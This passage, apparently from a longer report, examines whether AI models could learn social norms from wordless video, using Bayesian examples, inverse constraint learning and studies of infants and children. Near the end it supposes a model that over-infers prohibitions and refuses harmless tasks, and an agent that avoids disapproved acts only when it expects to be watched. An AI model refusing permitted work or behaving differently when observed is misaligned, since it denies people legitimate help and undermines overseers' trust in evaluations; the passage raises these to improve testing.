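Now suppose people break the norm a tenth as often, in only 0.2% of the situations. The collection then holds two sanctioned breaches and 9,980 cases of compliance. As the sceptics warn, the best-kept norms produce the fewest sanctions to learn from, which is also why Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had to stage their violations. A widely ignored norm may also produce few sanctions if bystanders stop objecting, as they seem to in dirty streets. Sanctions should therefore be most common for norms that most people keep and a fair number break.

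A bigger collection helps, up to a point. Ten million queue situations at the same rates would contain 20,000 sanctioned breaches, but there would still be only one for every 490 cases of compliance. Whether that is enough depends on how much a learner infers from each sanction.

At the same rate, an audit of 500 randomly sampled queue situations would find one sanctioned breach on average, and would have about a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of finding none. Finding none would show only that the true rate is probably below about 0.6% (three divided by the sample size, a common rule of thumb). Auditors will need to search separately for reactions, such as raised voices or people turning round, and keep those finds out of the estimated rates. Küttner and colleagues stop at 15 sanctions per recording and note how much footage it took to find them, which gives a rate per hour.

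A search could also start with the footage most likely to contain objections. Molho and colleagues found that people were more willing to confront someone they valued, someone who had wronged them personally, or someone over whom they had power. Footage of family breakfasts should therefore contain more visible sanctions than footage of a station concourse.

### Why the camera was running

Cameras don't run at random, although all these calculations assume they do. People often film because something unusual is happening, and they share what they think others will watch.

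Pranks are an obvious case. Suppose the 10,000 queues also included 100 clips in which a comedian pushes in to provoke a reaction and gets one. The share of situations with a breach would rise only from 2% to 3%, but the share of breaches that draw a reaction would rise from 10% to 40%, and five in six of the reactions would be to the comedian. A model trained on this collection might predict outbursts that seldom happen in real queues. Edited highlights cause a similar distortion, because an editor who wants an argument cuts the ten minutes of patient waiting before it.

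People who know they are being filmed may also behave better or object more politely. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis kept their passengers unaware of the experiment for this reason. The effect is hard to correct for because hidden cameras raise privacy problems, but an audit can at least report openly filmed scenes separately.

Fiction contains many breaches of norms. In the benchmark part of *VideoNorms*, characters break the norm in 36.3% of the American items and 17.1% of the Chinese ones. These figures don't estimate how often people misbehave, even on television, because the researchers included comedies partly for the breaches in their jokes, and each item is a norm that Gemini had picked out as relevant. Criticism was the largest category in the American items, at 33.7%, so scripted television may at least be a good place to find people objecting to each other.

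Scripted video also has signals that ordinary life lacks. When a character opens a drawer that isn't hers, the music might darken, the director might cut to her sister's face in the doorway, and two episodes later the character might lose her inheritance. These signals don't need words, so they remain in wordless video. They could help a model a good deal, even with norms like privacy that are otherwise hard to see on video.

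But music and cuts to a character's face convey a storyteller's judgements, which follow the conventions of the genre. In a sitcom, the audience laughs at an insult, and a model could mistake the laughter for approval. A robot in a real post office won't have music or reaction shots to guide it.

### Speech on the soundtrack

The share of video with speech varies so much by source that a figure from one collection is of little use for another. Tutorials often have narration throughout, while many street cameras record no sound. Developers can measure the share by running speech recognition on a random sample from each source and reporting the proportion of clips and of minutes that contain intelligible words. They should count captions and other on-screen text separately, because these remain when the audio is removed.

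The share of talk in a video collection matters only if the speech is included in the training data. Developers may discard the soundtrack, train on the audio, or transcribe the speech and train on the text. Discarding the soundtrack removes the spoken commentary but leaves the gestures and facial expressions that went with it.

Some kinds of sanction are easier to recognize than others with the sound off. In a conference abstract on filmed breakfasts, board games and car rides in four European countries, Rossi, Zinken and colleagues distinguish directive sanctions, which aim to correct the conduct, from moralizing ones, which criticize or ridicule the offender, often after the chance to correct it has passed. Directive sanctions tend to get an immediate correction, so a viewer may still see a child put back the last piece of toast. If she has already eaten it and her father tells her she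 was greedy, her expression may be the only visible sign of the sanction.

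## Inferring a rule from conduct and from reactions to it

A clinic's waiting room has ten seats, all equally comfortable and equally close to the door. A camera films ten patients who come in alone on different days, and none of them sits in either of the two seats by the window. No sign marks those seats, and nobody on the recording mentions them. A viewer may still suspect that they are off limits, perhaps because the staff keep them for people who feel faint.

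Bayes' rule turns this kind of suspicion into a calculation. For a norm and some conduct that a learner has observed, it is

P(norm | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | norm) × P(norm)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(norm), the prior, is how probable the norm seemed before the learner saw anything. P(conduct | norm), the likelihood, is how probable the conduct would be if the norm existed. The learner multiplies the two for every explanation it is considering, including that there is no norm, and then scales the results to add up to 1. Each scaled result is a posterior, the probability of that explanation after the observation.

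This calculation shows what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the footage, and therefore roughly the most a model could learn from it. Video models don't carry out the calculation explicitly. The numbers in the clinic example and the later shop example are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Two empty seats

Window seats that stay empty are evidence of a rule against sitting in them. If there is no rule, each patient takes any given seat with probability 1/10. If a rule bars the two window seats, the probability is 1/8 for each of the other eight. Each choice of a seat away from the window is therefore 10/8 times as probable with the rule as without it. Ten such choices are (10/8)¹⁰, or about 9, times as probable, and twenty are about 87 times as probable.

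The 9 to 1 figure holds only if the viewer had the window seats in mind beforehand. Ten people choosing freely will leave three or four of the ten seats unused on average, so a viewer who looks for unused seats afterwards will nearly always find some. A sensible prior corrects for this by taking all 45 possible pairs of seats into account. A viewer might think it as likely as not that some pair is off limits, but suspect no pair more than another. Even if the ten patients use all of the other eight seats, the probability of a rule against the window pair is only about 0.17. It rises to 0.66 after twenty patients and 0.95 after thirty.

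The absence of a behaviour is also weak evidence of a norm against it when few people would do it anyway. Suppose one visitor in a thousand would lie down on the reception desk if no norm discouraged it. Seeing a hundred visitors stay off the desk then favours the existence of a norm by only 1.1 to 1, but seeing ten thousand do so favours it by more than 20,000 to 1. A very large collection of video could therefore reveal even a norm that hardly anyone breaks, which partly answers the sceptics' worry about such norms.

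But the learner would have to know the one-in-a-thousand figure, which describes what people do without the norm. It could get this from footage of places where the norm doesn't apply, or from a general understanding of what people want. For something like theft, which people condemn almost everywhere, such footage may not exist.

### How far a rule reaches

The seat calculation is an example of what psychologists call the size principle. Among the explanations that fit the evidence, it favours the one that allows the fewest possibilities, and each further observation that fits multiplies that explanation's advantage. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) compares this to noticing a suspicious coincidence. If people were free to sit anywhere, it would be odd for all of them to avoid the window.

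The same principle can help a learner work out what a rule covers. Suppose people on a station platform are sometimes scolded over litter. A narrow rule would forbid dropping it. A broad rule would also forbid walking past someone else's litter. Under the broad rule, some of those scolded should be passers-by. If passers-by make up half of the offenders under that rule, five scoldings that all go to droppers favour the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

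Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that this can explain how children learn rules narrower than a utilitarian's, which would judge conduct by its outcome alone. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants in their experiments saw examples of violations in which somebody caused an outcome. The participants extended the rule to other acts that caused such outcomes but not to failures to prevent them.

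One example of a violation was enough to produce this result, which is surprising because the size principle supports only weak inferences from a single observation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to be about acts because they have noticed that most rules they know are, rather than because of an innate bias. If they are right, a model that had learned many norms from video might need less evidence for each new one.

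Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to decide who a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a particular item, such as a ribbon. Participants then saw four members of one group wearing ribbons, each labeled "This is against the rule", and judged whether anyone else wearing a ribbon would also be breaking the rule.

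When the four offenders came from a group that made up 20% of the island, 54% of the usable responses confined the rule to that group. When they came from a group that made up 80%, the share was 43%. The shift is in the direction the size principle predicts, but it is small. If the four were a random sample of offenders, the evidence would favour the narrow rule by more than 600 to 1 for the small group and by less than 3 to 1 for the large one. People also inferred wide rules more often than the researchers' Bayesian model predicted.

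In these experiments, participants knew which acts were violations because the researchers told them. A learner watching wordless video has to infer which acts are violations from what people avoid doing or how others react.

### A rule or a taste

Shoppers can leave a small supermarket by a near door or a far door. A viewer who sees five of them leave by the far door considers three possibilities: a rule forbids using the near door, the shoppers all prefer the far door, or neither is true.

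| Explanation | Prior | Chance that a shopper uses the far door | Posterior after five far-door exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against the near door | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Shared taste for the far door | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Five exits are enough to make "neither" very improbable. But the taste is still twice as probable as the rule, as it was at the start, because the two explanations predict the exits equally well. Five thousand more exits by the far door would not change this. Training a model to predict footage doesn't help either, since the model would make the same predictions whether it attributed the exits to taste or to a rule.

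To tell a rule from a preference, a learner needs footage of situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour. Suppose that on wet days using the far door means walking through the rain. Shoppers who are following a rule might still use it 80% of the time, while those who merely like it might do so 40% of the time. Five far-door exits in the rain would then favour the rule by 32 to 1 and raise its probability from 0.33 to about 0.94. In general, conduct is better evidence of a norm when it has a drawback for the people doing it.

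Watching different people also helps, as long as their tastes are independent. If each shopper has a separate 2-in-9 chance of liking the far door, five different shoppers are unlikely to agree by accident, and the rule's probability after five exits is about 0.93 instead of 0.33. The same idea underlies the account of norms that Tan and Ong propose, in which everyone in a setting shares a norm as a constraint, while desires vary from person to person. But people share many desires too. If the bus stop is outside the far door, most shoppers will use that door whether or not there is a rule.

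### When the goal is known

Robotics researchers have a method for inferring rules from conduct when they already know what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning works out someone's goal from their behaviour. Inverse constraint learning starts from a known goal and works out what the person is avoiding. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that works as follows:

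1. Describe the setting as a set of places and moves, and give every possible path ξ a reward R(ξ) that is higher the better it serves the goal, such as getting across a room quickly.
2. Work out how often people would take each path if nothing were off limits, using P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z. Z is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. List possible constraints, such as "never step on this square", and discard any that somebody in the recordings breaks.
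4. From the rest, pick the constraint that rules out the largest share of the paths expected in step 2. Add it, and repeat until a further constraint hardly improves the fit.

As with the seats, ruling out paths that people would otherwise take makes the paths they did take more probable.

Scobee and Sastry tried to infer a rule from recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first used recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle to estimate the reward, a measure of what the walkers were trying to achieve. The method then correctly predicted an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares by mistake. In a simulated test, it missed a move that was off limits because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. Similarly, if people in a video have no reason to lie down on the reception desk, the fact that they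 don't do it is little evidence of a rule against it.

If the list in step 3 includes every possible combination of constraints, the procedure always selects the most restrictive one, which forbids everything that nobody in the recordings did. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by considering simple constraints one at a time and stopping early. A learner of social norms needs some similar limit, or it will treat any behavior missing from its footage as prohibited.

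A learner that knows the goal can tell a rule from a taste. If it knows that shoppers want the shortest way to their cars, and the route through the near door is shorter, it can rule out a taste for the far door. Later versions of the method also assume that the goal is known. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to settings where actions have uncertain results, but still take the "task objective" as given. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from a given model of the setting.

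Developers rarely have such a model for people in ordinary video. The closest equivalent to the empty floor would be footage of the same supermarket before the rule took effect, or of similar supermarkets without the rule.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires recordings in which nobody breaks the rule. If one shopper left by the near door, the method would drop the rule against doing so from its list. They acknowledge this drawback, which is serious for social norms because people do break them. In the made-up post office with 10,000 queue situations, the method could not learn that queueing is a norm because 200 people pushed in.

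A Bayesian learner can allow for occasional breaches, as Oldenburg and Tan (2024) show in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. In a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river that needs cleaning, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms, and no agent punished another. The newcomer started with a list of 68 possible norms and a planning model that predicted how each would change the others' behaviour. By the end of an episode, it had learned 83% of the active norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was confident of were in force. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so the newcomer picked up more false norms as it kept watching.

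Some of the mistakes came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The agents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody ever moved around while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving around then was against the rules. It sometimes learned overlapping versions of one norm, because it updated its belief in each norm separately and could count the same conduct as evidence for several. It also tended to infer that farmers had no obligation to pay cleaners in apples, when in fact they did, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

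### A glare at the door

A sixth shopper now leaves by the near door. This has a probability of 0.05 under both the rule and the taste, so it makes "neither" slightly more probable but leaves the rule at about 0.33. Other people's responses matter more. Suppose that when somebody uses the near door, a bystander glares with probability 0.3 if there is a rule and 0.01 if there isn't, since people occasionally glare for other reasons.

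If somebody glares, the probability of the rule is

(0.33 × 0.3) / (0.33 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

If nobody does, it is

(0.33 × 0.7) / (0.33 × 0.7 + 0.67 × 0.99) ≈ 0.26

One glare therefore largely settles a question that no amount of ordinary compliance could. Silence is much weaker evidence, because bystanders often let a breach pass. It would take about ten silent responses to cancel one glare. When reactions are rarer, as they tend to be in real footage, silence is weaker still. If a glare follows only 10% of breaches when the rule exists, a glare still raises the rule's probability to 0.83, while silence lowers it only to 0.31.

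Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Their 200 American participants, recruited online, read two short illustrated stories rather than watching anything. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or stays silent. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy either asks Avery to pick it up or stays silent.

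Each participant answered one of five sets of questions about each story. Answers to four of the sets were inputs to the calculation, such as how likely someone who doesn't want to return a tray is to return it anyway if there is a norm. For the fifth set, about 50 people per story judged how likely the norm and the characters' desires were, given what the characters did. The researchers compared these judgments with the predictions of five models, which differ in the causes of action they include.

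| Model | What causes an action | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norm and desire, and the norm also changes what people want | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norm and desire, independently of each other | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Desire, which the norm can change | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | Desire | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | Norm | 0.384 | 0.461 |

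On average, participants thought the norm less likely to exist after someone broke it, then more likely once someone objected. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, which has the highest average correlation, though only slightly higher than the joint-effect model's (0.939 to 0.931). The answers to the other questions support it better, because participants thought that a norm changes what people want and also affects what they do when their wants stay the same. The tray story barely distinguishes the models, since the one without any norm did as well as the fully connected one. In the litter story, the desire-mediation model overestimated how likely participants would think the norm was after Avery dropped the paper, because it attributed the act mainly to what Avery wanted.

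The study shows that adults combine conduct and reactions about as a Bayesian would, but the participants got a good deal of help from words. The questions stated the norm, so participants didn't have to think of it themselves, and Casey and Darcy objected by speaking. Many participants were also already certain that the norm existed when no one in the story had done anything yet. Tan and Ong suggest that future experiments use an unfamiliar setting, which would put participants in a position closer to that of a model that starts from footage.

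### What a glare leaves open

The calculation in the door example assumed that the learner can already recognize a glare, and mistakes about this weaken the inference considerably. Suppose the learner recognizes every real glare but also mistakes a tenth of neutral faces for glares, perhaps because people squint when they come out into the sun. An apparent glare would then raise the rule's probability to only about 0.62, not 0.94.

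A learner who looks only for responses that harm the offender will miss some sanctions. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, report that people interpret punishment as a message, and that they expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates as much. For example, a raised eyebrow doesn't harm the shopper, but it may stop her from ever using the near door again.

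As the sceptics say of frowns, a glare doesn't show what provoked it, but more examples can narrow down the cause. Suppose a woman leaving by the near door gets a glare while she is talking loudly on her phone, holding a dog's lead and letting the door slam behind her. If the next person to get a glare there has no phone and no dog, the remaining possible causes are the use of that door and the slam. This works well when the possible causes occur in different combinations, but some nearly always occur together. If the near door is the only one that slams, a learner may need a lot of footage to tell whether people object to the use of that door or to the noise.

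People solve this problem partly by knowing what others tend to blame each other for. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues describe a student who blames George more than Amanda for a failed group project. Readers infer that George didn't try very hard, because they know that laziness attracts blame. Formally, readers start from a model of P(blame | cause) and use Bayes' rule to get P(cause | blame). A learner that doesn't yet know what people blame each other for lacks this model. It could gradually learn both what attracts blame and how to interpret it, starting with simple cases such as a slap followed by tears, but it has to learn more from each clip than Davis and colleagues' participants did.

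A reaction also reflects the motives of the person who reacts. The man who glares may be the shopper's former husband. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, describe how an observer has to infer two things at once:

P(wrongness, motives | punishment) ∝ P(punishment | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

An observer who sees an act punished will mostly learn about the act if they trust the punisher, but about the punisher if they already know the act is harmless.

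Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a longer study also titled *What people learn from punishment*, tested this with 358 people who read about invented societies. In one story, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". Participants thought daxing was more wrong if the authority punished it. But this effect was only about half as large when the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice as when it described the authority as just. When participants already believed the act was harmless, punishment made the authority look biased against the offender.

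The researchers give the example of universities that suspended student protesters in 2024. Some observers concluded that the protests had broken campus norms, and others that the universities were biased. Two models with different training could likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same clip. A longer recording can help if it shows whether the man at the door glares at everyone or only at his former wife.

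Even if the learner overcomes all these difficulties and knows that people object to using the near door, it still doesn't know whether the rule is moral or conventional. A conventional rule depends on the group's agreement or somebody's authority, so the manager could abolish it, but she couldn't abolish a moral rule. If the near door swings out into a nursery's play area, for example, using it is wrong even if the manager allows it, because the door could hit a child.

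The strength of the reaction is a poor guide here, because people often confront minor offenders and avoid serious ones. How widely a rule holds is a somewhat better guide. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report that people treat consensus on a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true and not just true for some group. A model could compare footage from many countries and suspect that norms that differ between them are conventional. But similar conduct is not the same as consensus in judgement, and some conventions are very widespread. The most direct evidence would be footage in which the manager waves people through the near door and bystanders object anyway, but such footage is probably rare.

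### In case of fire

The reason for a rule determines its exceptions. Suppose the shop closes the near door to customers so that people coming in don't collide with people going out. In a fire, everyone should ignore the rule and use whichever door is closer. If instead the door is closed because the steps outside it have collapsed, keeping people away from it matters even more in a fire, because a crowd in a hurry could fall. Footage from inside the shop on an ordinary day could be identical in both cases, with shoppers using the far door and glaring at the few who don't. A robot that had learned the rule perfectly from this footage wouldn't know which door to send people to in a fire.

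An optimist can reply that exceptions are conduct too, so a camera can film them. If staff pushing trolleys use the near door all day and nobody minds, a learner can infer that the rule doesn't cover them. The exceptions may also reveal the reason for the rule. If people with wheelchairs and pushchairs use the near door freely too, the steps can't have collapsed.

This works for common exceptions, but it takes more footage than one might expect, because an exempt person looks much like an offender whom nobody challenged. If bystanders glare at 30% of breaches, seven staff exits without a glare are needed to favour an exemption by 10 to 1. If they glare at 10%, 25 are needed. A busy supermarket would supply that many in a day or two, provided that the learner can recognize staff.

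Fires are much rarer, and a camera may run for decades without recording one. The best version of the reply is that a learner could use footage from elsewhere. News reports show people abandoning queues, leaving their belongings and running through doors marked "staff only" during emergencies. A model might learn from this footage that many everyday rules don't apply in a fire, and would then probably send the shoppers to the nearer door.

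That would be correct if the rule is there to prevent collisions and disastrous if the steps have collapsed. The robot could avoid the mistake if it had footage of the steps and understood that they were dangerous. Sometimes the reason for a rule is visible, and a model that knows enough about how people get hurt could work it out without any words. But many reasons can't be seen, such as a promise to the neighbours or a legal dispute over the land outside. Somebody would have to tell the robot those reasons, or it would have to read about them.

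## How much infants and children learn by watching

An eleven-month-old hears plenty of speech but understands very little of it, so nobody can explain to her why people queue. If she still comes to expect people to react in particular ways to particular behavior, she probably learned this by watching them and from how they treat her. That makes infants the closest human equivalent to a model that learns norms without moral commentary, though they differ from such a model in other ways.

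### Surprise at the wrong reaction

Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed animated stories to 30 eleven-month-olds in Leipzig. In one story, a cartoon character knocks two balls together. A second character does the same and joins the first, who looks happy and calls "hey". A third character either knocks the balls together or throws them in the air, and approaches the other two. The pair either welcomes the newcomer with happy faces and more "heys", or looks angry, says "arg" in a low voice and turns away. The stories have sound but no intelligible words, so they count as wordless video.

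The experiment combined the two actions with the two reactions, which gives four versions of each story.

| | The others approve | The others disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Third character does the same (conforms) | Match (C+) | Mismatch (C−) |
| Third character does something else | Mismatch (NC+) | Match (NC−) |

An eye-tracker measured the infants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. If infants expect conformity to bring approval and nonconformity to bring disapproval, their pupils should widen more at the mismatches. The quantity to look at is

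D = ½[(C−) + (NC+)] − ½[(C+) + (NC−)]

where each term is the average change in pupil size for that version. An infant who is merely startled by angry faces will react to both C− and NC−. One of these is in the first bracket and the other is in the second, so the effect cancels out. The same goes for an infant who reacts only to seeing a new action. D differs from zero only if the infant's response depends on how the action and the reaction go together.

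The pupils widened more at the mismatches (F(1,28) = 6.17, p = 0.019). If infants made no such connection, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 2% of experiments. Köster and Hepach had also predicted that infants would look longer at the mismatches, but they found no effect (p = 0.257). They suggest that infants' looking times depend more on whether a sight is new than on whether an event makes sense, and that five seconds may have been too short to measure looking times.

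The pupil result is based on little data. Infants averaged about ten usable trials out of a possible 24, and the researchers excluded another 15 infants because the eye-tracker had recorded too little. They also departed from their registered plan by measuring each infant's starting pupil size over two seconds instead of half a second, because the shorter period would have forced them to discard too many trials. None of this is unusual in research with babies, but a single result with p = 0.019 needs repeating. No direct replication appears to have been published.

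Köster and Hepach also tested whether infants simply expect anything irregular to annoy people. They showed infants scenes in which objects moved by themselves, twice in the same way and then a third time in the same way or a new one. Two characters watched and then reacted happily or angrily. Pupil measurements gave no sign that the infants expected anger at the irregular movement.

However, this control is weak because only 19 infants completed it for the pupil measure, with one trial for each version, always at the start of the session. An effect as large as the one in the main experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers measured starting pupil size differently in the two parts and therefore analysed them separately, so they did not test whether the infants responded more strongly to people than to objects.

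Köster and Hepach acknowledge that infants may instead have understood the reactions as liking and disliking. Infants could also expect characters who act alike to be friends without thinking that anyone ought to act alike. *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* supports this second possibility. It reports that when one puppet had imitated another, infants and toddlers expected the two to respond to each other's distress.

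Köster and Hepach also concede that the infants may have learned only how a group responds to conformity, not a standard that applies to other characters in other settings. They favour the view that infants understand norms implicitly before they can express that understanding. But their experiment tests only whether infants expect a certain reaction to a breach. A baby could expect that reaction and still be unable to apply the rule to a new case or tell a forbidden act from an odd one. People can also disapprove of an act that breaks no norm, such as telling a bad joke.

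In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), including Köster, found no clear sign that infants' pupils widen in response to unexpected events in general. They measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months who watched expected and unexpected events of four kinds, such as one solid object passing through another. The result makes pupil size a less dependable measure of surprise, but it doesn't refute the norm study, which used different events and slightly older infants.

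A better-known finding about infants has already failed to replicate in a large study. In 2007, researchers reported that babies who watched one puppet help another up a hill and a different puppet push it down usually reached for the helper. ManyBabies 4, a joint effort by 37 laboratories, repeated the experiment with a final sample of 567 infants. About half of those who saw the social version chose the helper, as expected by chance. The preference may still exist in older infants or in other settings, but researchers evidently need to check findings from a few dozen babies before building on them.

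### Rules that nobody made

By the age of three, children can object when someone breaks a norm, so researchers no longer have to rely on measuring their pupils. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 children of about that age. In each task, an adult performed an action with unfamiliar objects. In one, he used a suction cup to push a building block across a polystyrene board until it dropped into a gutter. The child then had a turn with the objects. Afterward, a hand puppet called Max got the block into the gutter by tilting the board, and the researchers noted whether the child objected.

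The adult never said there was a right way to do it. For half the children he handled the objects as if he knew them well, and for the other half as if he were making up the action on the spot. He also either showed the action to the child or performed it alone at a separate table without looking at anyone.

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when he seemed familiar with the objects, compared with 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he addressed the child made no difference. This suggests that children can learn norms without being taught them directly, which is encouraging for models trained on video, because people in ordinary footage, such as street scenes and family meals, rarely address the viewer.

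The protests at improvised actions suggested that three-year-olds might see norms everywhere. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, which reports two experiments with 48 children each. In the second, a woman pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something odd with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. She either demonstrated the action to the child, did it deliberately but on her own, or seemed to do it by accident. A puppet later got much the same result in a different way.

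| How the adult acted | Tasks with protest (out of 4), objects from her own bag | Tasks with protest (out of 4), junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated it to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Did it deliberately, on her own | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The children protested less often about the junk, but they still protested in roughly a fifth of the tasks in which the woman had acted deliberately. They rarely protested after an accident, so they weren't objecting to every difference between the woman and the puppet. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) report that young children also enforce norms they have made up themselves, starting at about the same age as they begin to enforce norms they attribute to adults.

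Some of these protests may not express a belief about what people ought to do. In the 2016 experiments, the researchers counted "You should not do it this way!" as a protest, but also "Push it with this one!" and silently showing the puppet the other method. Before the main tasks, the puppet had made real mistakes, such as trying to fit a disc on a peg sideways, and the researchers kept only children who had corrected or helped it at least once. This warm-up could have taught the children that correcting the puppet was part of the game. But it can't explain why they protested less after accidents, because every group had the same warm-up.

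Practice may matter too. In the 2011 study, children who fully copied the adult's action later protested in 70% of tasks when he had seemed familiar with the objects and in 42% when he had seemed to improvise. Children who didn't copy it at all hardly ever protested, but only 20 tasks involved no copying, and a child who wasn't interested would neither copy nor object. Still, children may become attached to a rule partly by acting on it, which a model trained only on video cannot do.

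All the demonstrations were live, and the adults spoke. An adult who was improvising said "Huh, what's that?", and one having an accident said "Oops!" A viewer of wordless video would have to tell these cases apart by other signs, some of which were present. In the 2011 demonstrations, for example, the improvising adult put a finger to his chin and shrugged after each step.

### The cost of a false alarm

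There was no norm about snail shells, so a child who protested was wrong. Statistically, the mistake is easy to describe. Suppose a child thinks there is a probability r that a strange object has one correct use, and can imagine k equally plausible uses. She then sees an adult choose one of them. Beforehand, the probability that there was a rule and that it required exactly this use was r/k. The probability that there was no rule and that the adult would happen to choose this use was (1 − r)/k. After seeing the action, the probability of a rule that requires it is

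(r/k) / (r/k + (1 − r)/k) = r

She can therefore infer from the choice what the rule would be if there were one, but the choice gives her no reason to think that there is one. If she believed beforehand that half of all strange objects have a correct use, she should still put the chance that this one does at one half. The same problem arose with the window seats in the clinic, where a viewer who had no particular seats in mind needed to see many more patients to become confident of a rule.

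A child who becomes confident that there is a rule after seeing one action must have either expected a rule already or noticed something about how the adult behaved. An adult who handles an object without hesitation has probably used it before, which is some evidence of an established way to use it. It is also reasonable for a small child to expect rules strongly, because the adults around her have them for cups, shoes, doors and most other things, and she knows few of them.

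A model doesn't automatically have either advantage. It might gain both from a large amount of footage, but a developer who built in a strong expectation of rules would also lead it to make the children's mistakes. For example, a kitchen robot that had seen a cook tap her spoon twice on the rim of a pot might always do the same, or correct a cook who didn't. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer made a similar mistake.

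The false rules that children infer usually do little harm, because somebody laughs or explains and the child drops the rule. A model that learns only from recordings gets no such correction. If it infers prohibitions too readily, it may refuse to do harmless things, and an evaluator who tests only real norms won't notice. Schmidt and colleagues think that children can't be treating every deliberate act as evidence of a rule, and that actions without an obvious purpose are especially likely to look like rules. A test of an agent should therefore include some pointless habits, to see whether it mistakes them for obligations.

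### When reactions don't change what children copy

In these experiments, only the child reacted to the unusual behaviour. By contrast, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, filmed a group's reactions and showed them to 44 three-year-olds on a television. Four adults, one after another, used the same slow method to get a toy out of a device, and a fifth used a quicker one. The others approved, disapproved or did not react. Each child then had a turn with the device, and later did the same with two more devices.

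A fourth group of children also saw no reaction, but watched three adults use the slow method and one adult use the quick method three times. This tested whether children simply copied whatever they had seen most often.

| Reaction to the quick method | Devices on which children first tried the slow method (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| Approval | 2.91 |
| Disapproval | 2.81 |
| None | 2.45 |
| None, each method shown three times | 2.18 |

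Children mostly copied the majority in every condition. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically reliable. That difference doesn't suggest that the group's reactions guided the children, because they copied the slow method most when the group had praised the quick one.

When the group in the film approved, one man said "Yes, that's a great way to do it!", and when it disapproved, he said "No, that's not how you do it!" So the children heard spoken commentary and saw smiles or frowns and gestures. If these cues had no visible effect on what the children did, that might suggest reactions teach young children very little.

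I think that would be too strong a conclusion.

Praise for the quick method doesn't imply that the slow one is wrong, so a child could understand the remark and carry on as before. Disapproval could have made little difference, since most children copied the majority even when nobody reacted. Each condition also had only 11 children. Before the film, an experimenter had told the children that people would show them how they used the device, which made the majority's method look like an instruction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what children did and couldn't tell how the children judged either method.

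Other experiments have found that reactions do affect children's behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe a study by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult do something with an object, such as pull a toy dumbbell apart. A second adult then responded either neutrally or angrily. Children were less likely to copy the action after the angry response, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. They had apparently learned how to do it and that it annoyed this person, but they may not have thought it was wrong, since they were willing to do it when she wasn't watching.

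In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Albert Bandura separated learning an act from performing it. Children watched a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll. In one version someone rewarded him afterwards, in another someone scolded and hit him, and in a third he faced no consequences. Children who had seen the punishment imitated fewer of the attacks. But when an experimenter offered the children treats for showing what the man had done, the difference disappeared. All three groups had learned the attacks equally well, and the punishment had affected only whether they performed them.

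The soundtrack of Bandura's film included the scolding, so the study doesn't show what the punishment would have conveyed without words. Children in Bandura's study could also leave the doll alone, whereas those in the television study who wanted the toy had to use one of the two methods. But the distinction between what an observer has learned and what it does applies to artificial agents too. An agent that copies a disapproved act may still be able to predict the disapproval, and one that avoids the act may do so only because it expects to be seen. An evaluator needs to test what the agent expects separately from what it does, and to test its conduct with and without onlookers.

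### What people there do, and what is acceptable

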